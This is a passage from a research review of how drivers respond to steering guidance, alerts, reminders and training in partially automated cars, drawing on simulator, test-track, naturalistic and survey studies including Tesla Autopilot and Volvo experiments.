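A simulator experiment published in 2015 compared guidance that acted all the time with guidance that acted only past a margin. Thirty-two people drove an empty single-lane road at an automatically controlled 100 km/h. The software predicted where the car would be one second later, and the continuous version then applied a torque of

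*T* = *K*(*D* × distance from the lane centre + *P* × heading error),

where *D* and *P* are fixed weights and *K* sets the overall strength. A stronger version doubled *K*. Two other versions did nothing until the predicted distance exceeded 0.5 metres. One of these stopped as soon as the car was back within the margin, and the other kept guiding until it was within 0.1 metres of the centre.

Everyone drove once with each version and once without guidance. Near the end of each drive, the guidance stopped without warning just before a bend. The table compares that bend with an identical one earlier in the drive.

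| Guidance | Average distance from lane centre (m) | Greatest distance in the earlier bend (m) | Greatest distance after guidance stopped (m) | Satisfaction (−2 to +2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Only past 0.5 m | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.46 | −0.01 |
| Past 0.5 m, then back to the centre | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Continuous | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Continuous, double strength | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.30 |

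All four versions prevented large errors about equally well. Continuous guidance kept drivers closer to the centre, and they liked the normal-strength version better than guidance that cut in and out at 0.5 metres. They also reacted slightly faster to lights in a second task, averaging 0.61 seconds compared with 0.63.

The order reversed when the guidance stopped. Drivers who had received the strongest guidance strayed farthest, and those who had been steering for themselves within a margin were barely affected. The danger was brief, and it was modest because even after the strongest guidance drivers were on average at least 3.7 seconds from crossing a line. But the road was wide and empty, and the drives lasted only about seven minutes. Months of use might produce larger errors.

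Some drivers resisted the strong guidance and others almost let go of the wheel. For most of the drive, letting go would have produced an average error of 0.16 metres, compared with 0.23 metres for people steering by themselves. Guidance that also steers can therefore teach drivers to stop steering. Because the motor was steering too, the better lane-keeping does not show that drivers learned anything from what they felt.

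Continuous guidance did have an advantage for supervision, in that drivers usually noticed when it stopped. Most drivers who received guidance only outside a margin did not notice, because they had been outside it only about 3 percent of the time and were used to feeling nothing. A tone at shutdown would alert them, provided that the system can detect its own failure.

The continuous versions corrected both position and heading, while the others corrected only position, so the heading correction may explain some of the smoother driving. Even so, the satisfaction scores suggest that people will accept a constant signal when it comes through a control they already hold and helps with what they are already doing, neither of which was true of the truck's hiss.

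### Vibrations as a code

Vibration can also convey information about the road if people learn what each pattern means. In Pandey's experiment, 134 students played the phone game Fruit Ninja in a simulated Level 4 car, which is designed to drive itself in set conditions without relying on a person to take over. Half wore two small vibrating devices on one arm, which gave 25 seconds' warning of an accident, a traffic jam, roadworks, an animal on the road or a closed road, with a different pattern for each.

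Students with the vibrations identified an average of 4.3 of the five situations, while those without them identified 3.3 (p < .001). The vibrations did not lower their game scores, and the students rated them as not disruptive. But the students had first spent ten minutes learning the code and five being tested on it. Some still confused the patterns for roadworks and an animal, and roadworks was the only situation that the vibrations did not help them identify reliably. Five messages may be close to the practical limit for casual users, and the roadworks pattern does not indicate which lane is closed.

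The students with vibrations also looked up far less, 36 times on average compared with 134. That is convenient in a car that needs no supervision, but it would be a serious fault in a Level 2 car, where the driver has to catch hazards that the car has not detected and so cannot signal. The higher scores are also less impressive than they look, because students could answer many of the questions by remembering what the coded vibrations had signalled about the road ahead, without any fuller picture of the traffic.

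### Attracting attention and explaining

Pictures can convey a wider range of messages, but drivers do not always understand them. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Exercise Caution When Incorporating Numeric Values into Visual Advanced Driver Assistance System* (2025) draws lessons from a 2024 simulator study in Germany, in which 60 people drove with adaptive warnings. Some did not understand symbols that showed time to collision as a number, and preferred distances or simpler pictures. More and less experienced drivers differed in how easy they found the system to use, which affected whether they accepted it. The department suggests giving people more time to learn such warnings.

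That finding is a reason to show time to collision as a growing shape, as Seppelt and Lee did, rather than print "2.1 s" on the dashboard. It also means a visual explanation has to be simple enough to understand at a glance or appear early enough for the driver to study it.

A short sound with an icon is the best-supported way to attract attention, and it produced the fastest braking among distracted drivers using adaptive cruise control. A seat vibration or brake pulse is a reasonable substitute where noise is a problem. Adding every available signal at once is risky unless the signals are designed to feel like one event. Carmakers that escalate from one channel to several can reserve the most intrusive combination for drivers who have not responded.

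Vision is the better channel for explanations, mainly because a display can show a cause and a quantity together and keep both in view. There is less direct evidence for this than the AAA Foundation's neat division implies, since neither the 2008 study nor the truck study tested what drivers learned about the automation's limits. Spoken explanations may deserve more attention than they have received, particularly when the radar signal is lost and the driver has a little time but nothing useful to see. Steering torque can make the automation's activity easy to feel, but it cannot convey why the system is having difficulty, and the driver of a hands-free car may not be touching the wheel.

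## Experiments on reminders and prompts to supervise

A sound can make a distracted driver look back at the road, but what happens next depends on what the driver expects the car to do. Experiments on reminders help separate the problem of where drivers look from the problem of what they expect, because in one experiment more than a quarter of the drivers hit an object in plain view.

### What drivers can learn from each kind of message

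Suppose a Level 2 car steers smoothly and follows traffic well but cannot detect a bag of rubbish in its lane. An attention reminder such as "Keep your hands on the wheel" has the same wording on an empty motorway as it does just before the bag, so the driver can't learn from it what the car fails to detect. A driver who is already watching the road won't get the reminder, and might take its absence as a sign that all is well.

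A context-specific reminder such as "Roadworks ahead: look out for objects in your lane" directs the driver's attention to the right place and hints at a weakness of the system. But the car has to detect the roadworks with its cameras or get their location from a map, and it cannot display a message about an object, such as a bag, that it hasn't detected. Some of these prompts concern only the road, so a driver who checks for a bend ahead doesn't find out whether the car can steer around it.

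Instruction before driving can cover limits that the car cannot detect at the time. For example, drivers can be told that the system does not detect objects on the road, such as a bag. But they have to remember this, perhaps weeks later, and connect it with a dark shape 60 metres ahead.

### A bag in the road after thirty quiet minutes

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) combined instruction with attention reminders in experiments on a test track. The 106 drivers supervised a Volvo XC90 with special partial automation software, more capable than the systems then on sale, that steered and kept its distance almost perfectly. The car followed another XC90, under robot control, at about 70 km/h on a rural road with no other traffic. After 30 minutes, the lead car swerved around an object in the lane, either a full garbage bag or a balloon made to look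 like a stationary car. The driver then had about three seconds before reaching the object.

In the first of three experiments, 30 drivers got no reminders. The researchers told them that the car could drive itself for the whole trip but that they should supervise it, and asked them to keep their hands off the wheel. Every driver looked away from the road for more than two seconds, and 11 looked away for more than eight. One gazed at the centre of the steering wheel for almost 40 seconds, and another was asleep when the lead car swerved. In this experiment the car braked for the balloon by itself, and only one driver started steering before it did.

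The 16 drivers in the second experiment read a two-page manual about the car's limitations and their own responsibility for safety. They also had an attention reminder, a message that appeared on the instrument panel if they looked away continuously for 3.4 seconds or had mostly been looking elsewhere for 12 seconds. If they still didn't look back, the icon turned red and the car slowed gently. None of them looked away for more than eight seconds.

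For the third experiment, 60 drivers took a half-hour lesson, most of them between a day and two weeks before the drive. It covered their responsibilities and the car's limits, including that the car did not detect objects on the road. A video showed a driver having to brake or steer around an obstacle. During the drive, half the drivers received only the attention reminder. The other half also saw a message after five seconds without hands on the wheel and heard a sound after ten.

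In the second and third experiments, the car neither braked for the object nor warned the driver.

| Instruction | Reminder | Object | Drivers | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-page manual | Eyes on the road | Garbage bag | 16 | 5 |
| Lesson | Eyes on the road | Garbage bag | 15 | 4 |
| Lesson | Eyes on the road | Balloon car | 15 | 3 |
| Lesson | Eyes on the road, hands on the wheel | Garbage bag | 15 | 4 |
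| Lesson | Eyes on the road, hands on the wheel | Balloon car | 15 | 5 |

Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28 percent) hit the object. The crash rates did not differ significantly among the five groups. Seven of the nine drivers who crashed despite the hands-on-wheel reminder had been holding the wheel 15 seconds earlier.

The reminders seem to have worked as intended. From 15 to 10 seconds before the object, drivers in the second and third experiments looked at the path ahead 93 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent in the first. The fuller instructions may explain part of the difference, because no group received them without reminders.

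The study was too small to show that holding the wheel makes no difference. Its groups had 30 drivers each, and an experiment would need about 130 per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting even a large benefit, such as halving the crash rate from 28 to 14 percent. The results do show that holding the wheel and facing the road are not enough to keep every driver from crashing.

### Why drivers who were looking did not act

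Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to a mismatch between what drivers expected the car to do and what it did. Of the 16 drivers who crashed in the third experiment, 11 said they realised too late that they needed to intervene. Some had seen the object and waited for the car to brake or steer around it. In the last two experiments, drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car to handle the situation at an average of 6.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.8 for those who avoided the object.

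Even a driver who is unsure whether the car will brake can hesitate long enough to crash. At 70 km/h, an object that comes into view three seconds ahead is about 58 metres away. A driver who starts braking 1.5 seconds later can stop in time at 0.66 g, which is hard but possible. One who waits another half second to see what the car will do needs about 1 g, close to the most that ordinary tyres can manage on a dry road. Steering around the object takes less room than stopping, but waiting leaves less room for that too.

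These drivers had learned about the car's limits in the lesson, then saw it work for half an hour during the drive. In Lee and See's terms, the lesson was partly about process, while the drive showed only performance. The researchers suggest that trust built up during the drive can override what drivers learned beforehand. When asked why they had trusted the car so much, several drivers who had crashed said it had done nothing wrong up to then.

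Some drivers still failed to intervene after seeing the car fail once. Halfway through the second experiment, the car drifted into the next lane, and six of the 16 drivers did not steer it back. Fifteen minutes later, five of the 16 hit the bag. Perhaps their trust had recovered, as drivers' trust did after the swerves in Ebinger and colleagues' simulator. Or they may have learned only that the car could drift, which would not help them predict how it would respond to a bag.

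One weakness in the evidence for this explanation is that drivers rated their trust after the event. Drivers who had just hit a garbage bag had good reason to say that they had trusted the car, so the ratings can't show that high trust came before the collision.

Attention still mattered. In the last five seconds of the third experiment, about six of the 16 drivers who crashed looked away from the path, compared with about three of the 44 who did not crash. A difference that large would arise by chance only about 1 percent of the time. The drivers who looked away could still have been looking at the object when they hit it, but a brief look away, which a reminder with a 3.4-second delay cannot prevent, may have left some of them too little time to avoid it.

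Drivers can also look towards an object without noticing it. The object had been visible in a bend 14 seconds earlier, before the lead car hid it again. Six of the drivers who crashed in the third experiment said they had not noticed it until the lead car swerved, and a seventh was unsure, although all seven had been facing it in the bend.

The setting probably encouraged some drivers to wait. All 106 worked for Volvo Cars, two researchers rode with them, and some drivers said that hitting the target on a test track would probably not have been dangerous. Two of the five who hit the bag in the second experiment said they had decided not to intervene. No group drove the car manually, so it is unclear how many people would have hit the object without automation. The 28 percent figure is not a reliable estimate for public roads.

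Still, inattention alone is unlikely to explain these crashes, and an attention reminder is no further help to a driver who is already looking. Victor and colleagues conclude that carmakers should either build automation that doesn't depend on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver is in charge, for instance by having the driver and the automation share control throughout. The steering guidance in the previous section is one form of shared control, although some drivers almost let go of the wheel when given the strongest version.

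### Questions about the road

A prompt can also ask a question that requires the driver to check the road or traffic. Shipman (2025), in *How Simple Prompts Can Make Partially Automated Cars Safer*, describes two simulator experiments on partial automation by Xiaolu Bai and Jing Feng of North Carolina State University. On some drives, a beep announced a written question, such as whether the speed limit was still 55 mph or whether the car behind was following at a safe distance. Other drives had small-talk questions, such as whether the driver had eaten breakfast, or no questions. In each experiment, 24 drivers made six drives each and had to take over at some point in every drive, with a notification on some drives and without one on others.

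Drivers in the first experiment were free to use their phones or chat. The questions came about once a minute, according to *driving engagement in partially automated driving*, Bai's own account of the project. When the questions were about driving, drivers took over faster, crashed less, and spent less time on other activities. Small talk also improved takeovers compared with no questions, but by less. Feng's explanation is that drivers get bored when they have too little to do, so almost any question helps keep them alert.

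In the second experiment, a new group of drivers could earn money by solving anagrams on their phones. They performed worse than the first group, and the questions made almost no difference. With 24 drivers, the experiment could have missed a small benefit. But a prompt that works mainly on bored drivers is of limited use if the drivers in most danger are absorbed in their phones.

An attention reminder might do better there, because it responds when the driver looks away and can escalate until the driver looks up. The test-track study is weak evidence for this, since its drivers had no paid puzzle competing with the reminders for their attention.

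Bai and Feng asked drivers context-specific questions about the road, not about the automation. A driver who answers that there is a curve ahead has usefully looked at the road, but may still not know whether the car can steer through the curve. Every drive also included a takeover, so from the second drive onwards people had good reason to expect one. The experiments therefore tested attention, and could not show whether the questions would help someone whose car had worked perfectly for half an hour, let alone for months.

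A question could instead test what the driver expects the car to do. For example, "Would this car brake for an object in your lane?" requires the driver to think about the system as well as the road. The screen could then show the correct answer, so a driver who was wrong would find out before the mistake mattered. But the questions might quickly become tiresome, and a carmaker may not want to draw customers' attention to its product's limits once a minute.

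### Learning the limits during a drive

In a 2019 experiment with videos in a simulator, written information about the automation did not help people recognise when they needed to take over (cited in Souders, Agrawal and Peeta, 2022, *Impacts of In-vehicle Alert Systems on Situational Awareness and Driving Performance*).

A 2020 simulator study of partial automation tested a prototype digital tutor that helped drivers learn about the automation and try it out while they drove. Drivers came for three sessions, each with several traffic situations, and had to use the automation when they thought it was safe and switch it off when it wasn't. One group had the tutor during the first session, and the other read a brochure beforehand.

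Drivers with the tutor used the automation correctly more often in the first session, and their takeovers were better. They also less often relied on it inappropriately in all three sessions, including the two without the tutor. This suggests that they had learned something about the system and weren't merely following the tutor's instructions.

A strength of this study is that its task measured drivers' decisions to rely on the automation, whereas several of the display experiments told drivers to use it as much as possible. The tutor also solved a problem from the test track, where many drivers had trouble connecting what they had heard in a lesson with what they saw on the road. Drivers who hear about a limit while looking at the situation it applies to have less to remember and less to work out.

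By the last session, however, the tutor's users trusted the automation somewhat less than its abilities justified (under-trust). This is still poor calibration, but it is safer than over-trust, because a driver who steers manually on a road that the car could have handled is in much less danger than one who waits for the car to avoid a garbage bag. The comparison with a brochure also doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the timing of the instruction, since guided practice could also have produced it.

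### A reminder at the end of a video

A reminder that drivers heard once, before they set off, had the weakest effect. Souders, Agrawal and Peeta showed 134 people an introductory video about a simulated Level 3 car. Everyone saw the same explanation of the levels of automation, the driver's role at each level, and what this car could and couldn't do. The video then ended with a reminder to watch for hazards and be ready to take over for half of them, and with benefits that more advanced automation might bring for the rest. The researchers expected the second ending to give people an inflated idea of the car.

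Participants then made three motorway drives of 7 to 10 minutes each while typing sums into a tablet. Each drive ended with an event that might require a takeover, such as a broken-down vehicle hidden behind a bus. A chime sounded 6 to 8 seconds before the critical moment to warn that the automation might not be able to cope. For the broken-down vehicle, three quick chimes also signalled that the driver should take over.

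The two endings made no significant difference to how much people watched the road, how soon they looked up after the chime, how quickly they took over or how close they came to a collision. Three collisions occurred, two of them in the reminder group. The only clear difference was that people who had heard about future benefits came to rate such systems as more familiar, though still not very familiar.

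This is weak evidence against instruction in general. Both groups had just learned their role, so the experiment tested only the effect of the last part of a video. The chimes may also have hidden any difference in expectations. A driver who hears a chime several seconds before a hazard can respond well even after a misleading introduction, whereas the Volvo drivers got no alert for the bag.

The reminder also suits Level 3 automation poorly, because drivers don't have to supervise it. The researchers had also told participants that their pay would depend on the number of sums they completed as well as on safety. This gave them a financial reason to look at the tablet instead of the road, which made the experiment a hard test of a one-sentence reminder. In both groups, people watched the road less as the session went on.

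Stronger introductions may have larger effects. Souders and colleagues describe a 2018 simulator experiment that used a video, a text and a practice drive to raise trust in one group and lower it in another. The high-trust group watched the road less and was more likely to crash in a later emergency. But the high-trust group had practised taking over on a clear road, while the low-trust group had practised in a critical situation that resembled the emergency. Experiencing a failure may have changed people's expectations more than the video or text did.

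In the 2022 study, drivers kept a longer time to collision in later drives. The researchers attribute this to practice at taking over, which is plausible, but the events always came in the same order and the last was the mildest, so the experiment can't separate the effect of practice from that of easier events.

### Teaching responsibility instead of limitations

Most driver training lists situations in which the system may fail. DeGuzman (2023), in *Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, compared this approach with training about the driver's responsibility. Each version was a video of about eight minutes on ACC and lane keeping. The limitation video covered 41 situations in which one of the systems might not work. The responsibility video showed only two situations, each played twice. In one, a slower car cut in while the driver was looking at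 a phone, and the cars collided. In the second showing, the driver was watching the road and braked in time.

DeGuzman and Donmez (2022), in *Drivers don't need to learn all ADAS limitations*, had people watch the videos at home and found no difference between the two approaches in knowledge of the systems or in how people said they would use them. Both videos lowered trust in situations where the automation might not work. When the researchers spoke to participants again several weeks later, only three had experienced any of the limitations on the road, and the training's list of 41 is hard to remember without practice.

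Differences appeared when 40 people drove in a simulator. Of these drivers, 13 had seen the responsibility video, 13 the limitation video and 14 neither. All had an attention reminder, which showed a red eye after they looked away for three seconds and beeped after four. They could do a search task on a tablet, and each met eight hazards, four of which the automation could not handle.

Before any sign of a hazard, drivers who had seen the responsibility video took 75 percent fewer long looks (at least three seconds) at the tablet than untrained drivers (p = .004) and 65 percent fewer than those who had seen the limitation video (p = .04). They also took over earlier than both other groups. When another car was about to change lanes in front of them, which both videos covered, they were more likely than untrained drivers to prepare, for example by moving a foot towards the brake. *Training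 benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system*, the 2024 journal article on this experiment, likewise reports benefits from responsibility training but none from limitation training.

DeGuzman's drivers became more careful, but the groups did not differ significantly in what they knew about the system's limits. Yang and colleagues found the reverse with their boxes around detected objects, which improved drivers' knowledge but not their views on paying attention. DeGuzman's drivers may have learned a general expectation that the car might not act and that they would have to. They could then be ready for a bag in the road even if nobody had mentioned bags.

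However, the video may have worked because it showed two crashes and how to avoid them, rather than because of the label "responsibility". People may remember a collision better than item 27 on a list. A video that dramatised two limitations in the same way, without mentioning responsibility, might have done as well.

The experiment is also weaker evidence than it first appears about the benefit of adding training to a good attention reminder, because the red eye failed to appear for an average of 39 percent of the long looks that should have triggered it. Some of the benefit of training may have come from making up for these failures. With a more reliable reminder, untrained drivers might also have taken fewer long looks.

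The training led drivers to take over earlier, but this did not clearly make them safer. The smallest gap to the vehicle ahead was similar in all three groups, and the 16 collisions were too few to compare.

This makes the result easier to reconcile with the test-track study, where the lesson covered responsibility as well as limitations and 16 of the 60 drivers who took it still crashed. The two groups also had different experiences of their cars. DeGuzman's drivers had a practice drive in which another vehicle braked suddenly twice, once too hard for the automation to cope, and then met a hazard about every three minutes. Each hazard confirmed what they had learned from the responsibility video. The Volvo drivers in the third experiment had half an hour of faultless driving, which steadily contradicted their lesson. A harder test of the responsibility video would put 30 quiet minutes between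 the training and the first hazard.

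## How drivers respond to alerts in cars on the road

After half an hour of faultless automated driving on a test track, some drivers waited for the car to act. On ordinary roads, people use the same car for weeks or years, with their own phones, passengers and errands, so observing them shows how their behaviour changes as they get used to the automation. These observations are weaker evidence about causes than track tests, because researchers can't make the automation fail at a chosen moment and usually have to study the alerts the manufacturer installed.

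### A month with Tesla Autopilot

Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2025), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, followed 14 people who had never used partial automation and who each had a 2020 Tesla Model 3 as a personal car for a month. Tesla requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel while using its Level 2 system, Autopilot. Before the month began, participants had half an hour of instruction in the parked car and an hour of training on the road. In 12,161 miles (about 19,600 km) with Autopilot on, they received 3,858 attention reminders, roughly one every three miles.

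A reminder could escalate through four stages:

- A small icon of grey hands on a wheel appeared on the central touchscreen, with a request to apply slight turning force and a flashing blue light. This stage was silent and could last about 15 seconds.
- The hands turned red, the light flashed faster and a short tone sounded.
- Two short tones sounded.
- A large icon of red hands appeared, the tone became continuous and the car slowed down. The driver could not use Autopilot's steering again on that trip, a penalty known as a lockout.

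Drivers ended 98 percent of the reminders during the first, silent stage. Another 72 escalated, and 16 of those ended in a lockout.

| Week | First-stage alerts per 1,000 miles | Escalated alerts per 1,000 miles | Lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

Between the first and last weeks, the rate of first-stage alerts rose by 26 percent and the rate of escalated alerts fell by 64 percent. Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers learned how long they could do something else before the alerts became unpleasant. Their lapses in supervision became more frequent but shorter.

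The video supports this. In the seconds around first-stage alerts, the share of time drivers had neither hand on the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in week 4 than in week 1. The share they spent on activities unrelated to driving, such as using a phone, was 9 points higher. Drivers who let go of the wheel after an alert did so about a second sooner in week 4 than at the start.

The researchers also say that people learned to respond faster, but the evidence is mixed. In both the first week and the last, drivers whose hands were off the wheel took 2.8 seconds to put one back. But first-stage alerts became about 0.4 seconds shorter, perhaps because drivers already touching the wheel learned to nudge it sooner.

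Fourteen drivers are too few to show how common this pattern is. They averaged 276 alerts each, with a standard deviation of 381, so a few drivers must have produced a large share of the total. The statistical models gave each driver a different starting level but assumed the same trend for everyone, so the small p-values overstate the evidence for that trend. Tesla also updated its software during the study, and the researchers did not examine whether the updates affected drivers' behaviour. They analysed video only from around the alerts, so the 33-point rise does not describe whole trips.

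### A hand already on the wheel

In 52 percent of the first-stage alerts with usable video, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel. The car could not detect this because its sensors measured turning force, not touch. A driver who held the wheel lightly on a straight road, as Tesla requires, could still receive a reminder because they had no reason to turn it.

New users were the most likely to get an alert while holding the wheel. Drivers had a hand on the wheel at the start of 80 percent of alerts in the first week and 43 percent by the fourth. A larger share of alerts therefore went to drivers who had let go, but only because more drivers were letting go.

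The alert may even have contributed to that change. A driver who holds the wheel as instructed and still gets a reminder every few minutes learns that holding it doesn't prevent reminders. Letting go has much the same result, a silent icon that disappears after a nudge, so the alert gives drivers little reason to keep holding on. The study can't show that this reasoning led anyone to let go, since drivers might have relaxed anyway as they got used to the car.

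Drivers could reliably learn how to make the icon disappear, and none of the actions they used required looking at the road. They ended about two-thirds of the alerts by moving the wheel, occasionally with a knee or another part of the body. They ended another 14 percent with the scroll wheels on the steering wheel, which the car also registered as evidence of engagement, although drivers also use those controls for things other than driving.

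The first-stage alert drew drivers' eyes away from the road. Drivers looked at the road or mirrors 77 percent of the time before the alert and 56 percent of the time during it, while time spent looking at the touchscreen rose from 12 to 32 percent. The average alert lasted three seconds, so drivers spent about 0.6 seconds less watching the road per alert. That loss is small, but drivers who were already holding the wheel and watching traffic got no benefit to offset it.

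Like other attention reminders, the alert gave no information about the automation's limits. If anything, drivers were more likely to receive it when the automation was steering well, because drivers who must keep correcting the steering apply the force that the sensors measure.

The earlier base-rate calculation showed that false alerts are hard to avoid when hazards are rare. These false alerts had a simpler cause, which was that the car did not measure touch directly. A touch sensor would have prevented many of them.

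### Lockouts and persistent drivers

The lockout worked differently because it took away something drivers wanted. Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth, and Mueller and colleagues regard the slowdown and lockout as effective deterrents. But one driver had 12 of the 16 lockouts and three others had the rest, so most of the evidence for deterrence comes from one driver.

Three of the four tried to turn Autopilot back on during the same trip, two of them within two seconds. They may have missed the message or not understood that Autopilot would be unavailable until the next trip. In eight of the nine lockouts with usable video of the hands, the driver was touching the wheel when the first alert began. Some of these drivers may have ignored the icon because they thought they were already complying. Others may not have seen it, since the first tone usually came more than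 ten seconds later.

An earlier sound would have helped a driver who had been looking at a phone for that long. Mueller and colleagues suggest starting reminders sooner and escalating them faster, and adapting both to each driver's record. Drivers would then have less time for other activities, but with the same steering sensor, those who were already holding the wheel would also get more alerts.

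### Cameras that track the driver

The 2020 cars had cameras facing the driver, but Autopilot did not yet use them for monitoring. *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2023) reports that Tesla began camera monitoring on certain models in 2021. A car that tracks the driver's eyes can respond when the driver has one hand on the wheel and a phone in the other. Newer Teslas have at least partly replaced the kind of monitoring that cars in the month-long study used, so the study's alert rates may not apply to them.

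Better monitoring doesn't guarantee timely alerts. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US non-profit organisation, rates the safeguards in partial automation. It recommends that systems alert an inattentive driver in two forms, such as sight and sound, within 10 seconds, and add a third form or begin an emergency slowdown before 20 seconds. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* describes a test of the Lexus Teammate system in which the driver looked away and held a foam block in both hands. Alerts with sound began after 4 seconds and the slowdown after 16. The silent icon in the 2020 Teslas can last 15 seconds, so it would not meet the 10-second recommendation.

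A camera also can't detect what the driver expects the car to do, which was the problem in the test-track crashes.

### Six to eight weeks in five cars

The increase in alerts occurs in more than one manufacturer's cars. *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior Under Partial Vehicle Automation* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2023), a study for the AAA Foundation, followed 30 people who had never used vehicle automation. Each was trained on one of five cars with Level 2 automation, then drove it on their regular commute for six to eight weeks while cameras recorded them. System warnings became more frequent as the drivers gained experience, which the researchers interpret as a sign of more relaxed monitoring.

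Drivers also did more things unrelated to driving as the weeks passed, but the increase did not depend on whether the automation was on, so it may have come from getting comfortable in a particular car. The Tesla study had no comparison with manual driving, and its participants were getting used to the car and Autopilot at the same time, so some of the growth in phone use that Mueller and colleagues recorded might have happened without Autopilot.

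Strayer and colleagues measured workload before and after the weeks at home, using a task in which drivers respond to a simple repeated signal. At first, automation increased workload compared with manual driving, perhaps because drivers were watching the system carefully. After six to eight weeks, workload with automation had fallen on the less demanding stretch of highway. Drivers may have been supervising less, but they may also have needed less effort because they had learned the task well.

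The participants used the automation selectively. They had it on more than 70 percent of the time, a share that stayed fairly steady, but were less likely to use it when driving was demanding. This reliance was partly appropriate, in that they chose suitable roads for the automation, but they appear to have watched it less closely there. In surveys during the same period, they also became more comfortable using the system without monitoring it closely.

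### What regular users think of reminders

In 2021, Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli surveyed 604 US owners who regularly used one of three Level 2 systems. Tesla's Autopilot and the version of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist then on sale required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, while General Motors' Super Cruise allowed hands-free driving in some conditions and tracked the driver's gaze with a camera.

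| Answer | Super Cruise | ProPILOT Assist | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had received an attention reminder | 90% | 62% | 84% |
| Now did the other activity less often* | 7% | 34% | 36% |
| Now did the other activity more often* | 10% | 10% | 19% |
| Considered reminders extremely helpful | 56% | 57% | 57% |
| Felt comfortable letting the car drive without watching the road | 53% | 12% | 42% |

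*Among users who were doing something else when a reminder came.

Most people approved of the reminders, and only about a fifth of those who had received one found it at least somewhat annoying, which should reassure carmakers that worry about complaints. But approval is weak evidence that reminders change behavior. Super Cruise users valued reminders as much as anyone, yet hardly any of them said that reminders usually made them put away their phone or food.

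A few owners admitted to defeating the monitoring, for example by strapping a water bottle to the steering wheel. Nine Autopilot users who had been locked out said the car had not detected their hands even though they were on the wheel, which matches what the cameras recorded in the month-long study.

Nearly half of the Autopilot users had been forced to intervene when their car did something unexpected, compared with about a quarter of the other two groups. Yet 42 percent were comfortable letting the car drive without watching it, mostly on free-flowing motorways. They may have learned where surprises were likely and relaxed elsewhere, or their memory of the surprises may have faded as the car kept working well.

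The differences between systems may reflect their owners as well as their design. Super Cruise users, for instance, were older, and 61 percent of them drove the same model, the Cadillac CT6. People who want a hands-free car may also be more willing to stop watching the road. The survey excluded people who never or almost never used their system, so it can't show how many owners had stopped using theirs because of its alerts.

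A later IIHS survey, described in *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, compares designs somewhat better. Mueller questioned 1,260 regular users of Level 2 systems from four manufacturers. When the driver makes a small steering correction, the Ford and Nissan systems keep helping, while the General Motors and Tesla systems stop centring the car in its lane. Each pair included one system that allowed hands-free driving and one that did not. Drivers with the Ford and Nissan systems were 40 to 48 percent less likely to take their hands off the wheel, according to Autobody News' *Cooperative Steering Enhances Driver Safety in Partial Automation*.

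These are owners' reports about cars they chose, but the explanation is plausible, particularly for Autopilot. Its users had to apply enough force to the steering wheel for the sensor to detect, but not so much that the lane centring switched off. Drivers who have to turn the system back on after every correction have a reason to stop correcting it.

### Relying on warnings, ignoring them and switching them off

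Interviews can show why drivers respond as they do. *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use* (Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios, 2026) analysed telephone interviews with 60 Australian drivers whose cars had assistance features ranging from parking sensors to adaptive cruise control and lane keeping. Most of the warnings in the study were about the road or the driver's speed rather than the automation's limits.

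Some drivers relied on the warnings instead of checking for themselves. One was so used to a blind-spot indicator that, when driving a car without one, they took the absence of a light to mean the lane beside them was empty. This is the danger Norman describes with a blank screen, made worse because the car had no detector.

Other drivers ignored warnings or turned them off. One used lane-departure warnings only on rural roads, because narrow city lanes beside cycle lanes would have set them off constantly. This was sensible, since the warning was designed for wider roads. Another driver silenced speed warnings because the beeping was annoying, which is harder to justify.

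One driver who used ACC and lane keeping together described taking their hands off the wheel until the car beeped about a kilometre later, which would take 36 seconds at 100 km/h. The driver relied on the beep to know when to put their hands back on the wheel, as some of the Tesla drivers apparently did.

A warning can also teach a better habit. One driver kept farther from the car ahead to avoid hearing the forward-collision alarm. This effect of a discrete warning complicates the idea that only continuous feedback can encourage drivers to act early. It worked because the driver could easily connect the alarm with its cause, a short gap that was visible through the windscreen. A driver could not learn to avoid a lost radar signal in the same way.

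The interviews also include a case that an alarm might not have caught. A driver using ACC was approaching a red light and wondered why the car wasn't stopping. It had stopped at lights before, but only because a car in front had stopped first. The driver had misunderstood the ACC, which was working as designed.

Such accounts can't establish how common each response is. The participants volunteered, knew that the interview was about these systems, and in some cases had barely used them. They also described their own behaviour from memory, which is a poor way to measure how often someone ignores an alert.

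### Knowing which systems the car has

Drivers can't interpret a system's display correctly if they don't know the system exists. *Do I have it?* (Mohammad, Kim and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,487 US owners of cars from model year 2021 or later about whether their car had ACC and lane-keeping assistance. Every car had both, according to a catalogue of standard equipment, but 17.1 percent of owners said they had no ACC and 29.4 percent said they had no lane-keeping assistance.

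The real share of owners who did not know their cars had these features may be higher, because every car had them and anyone who guessed "yes" counted as correct. Owners were also more confident in their answers about lane keeping than about ACC, but more often wrong.

Owners who were correct and confident tended to mention experience with the system, clear feedback in the car or an explanation from the dealer. Those who were correct but unsure more often complained about confusing names and, for adaptive cruise control (ACC), unclear feedback. This supports better status displays, but the researchers recorded owners' own reasons and did not test different displays. Someone who uses ACC every day will also find its icon clearer than someone who has never switched it on.

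A better display may also fail to correct a driver's strong expectations. In *Mind Over Matter*, Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson (2025) observed and interviewed drivers using different driving automation systems. They found mode confusion and other errors regardless of the interface, and identified drivers' preconceptions as a major cause.

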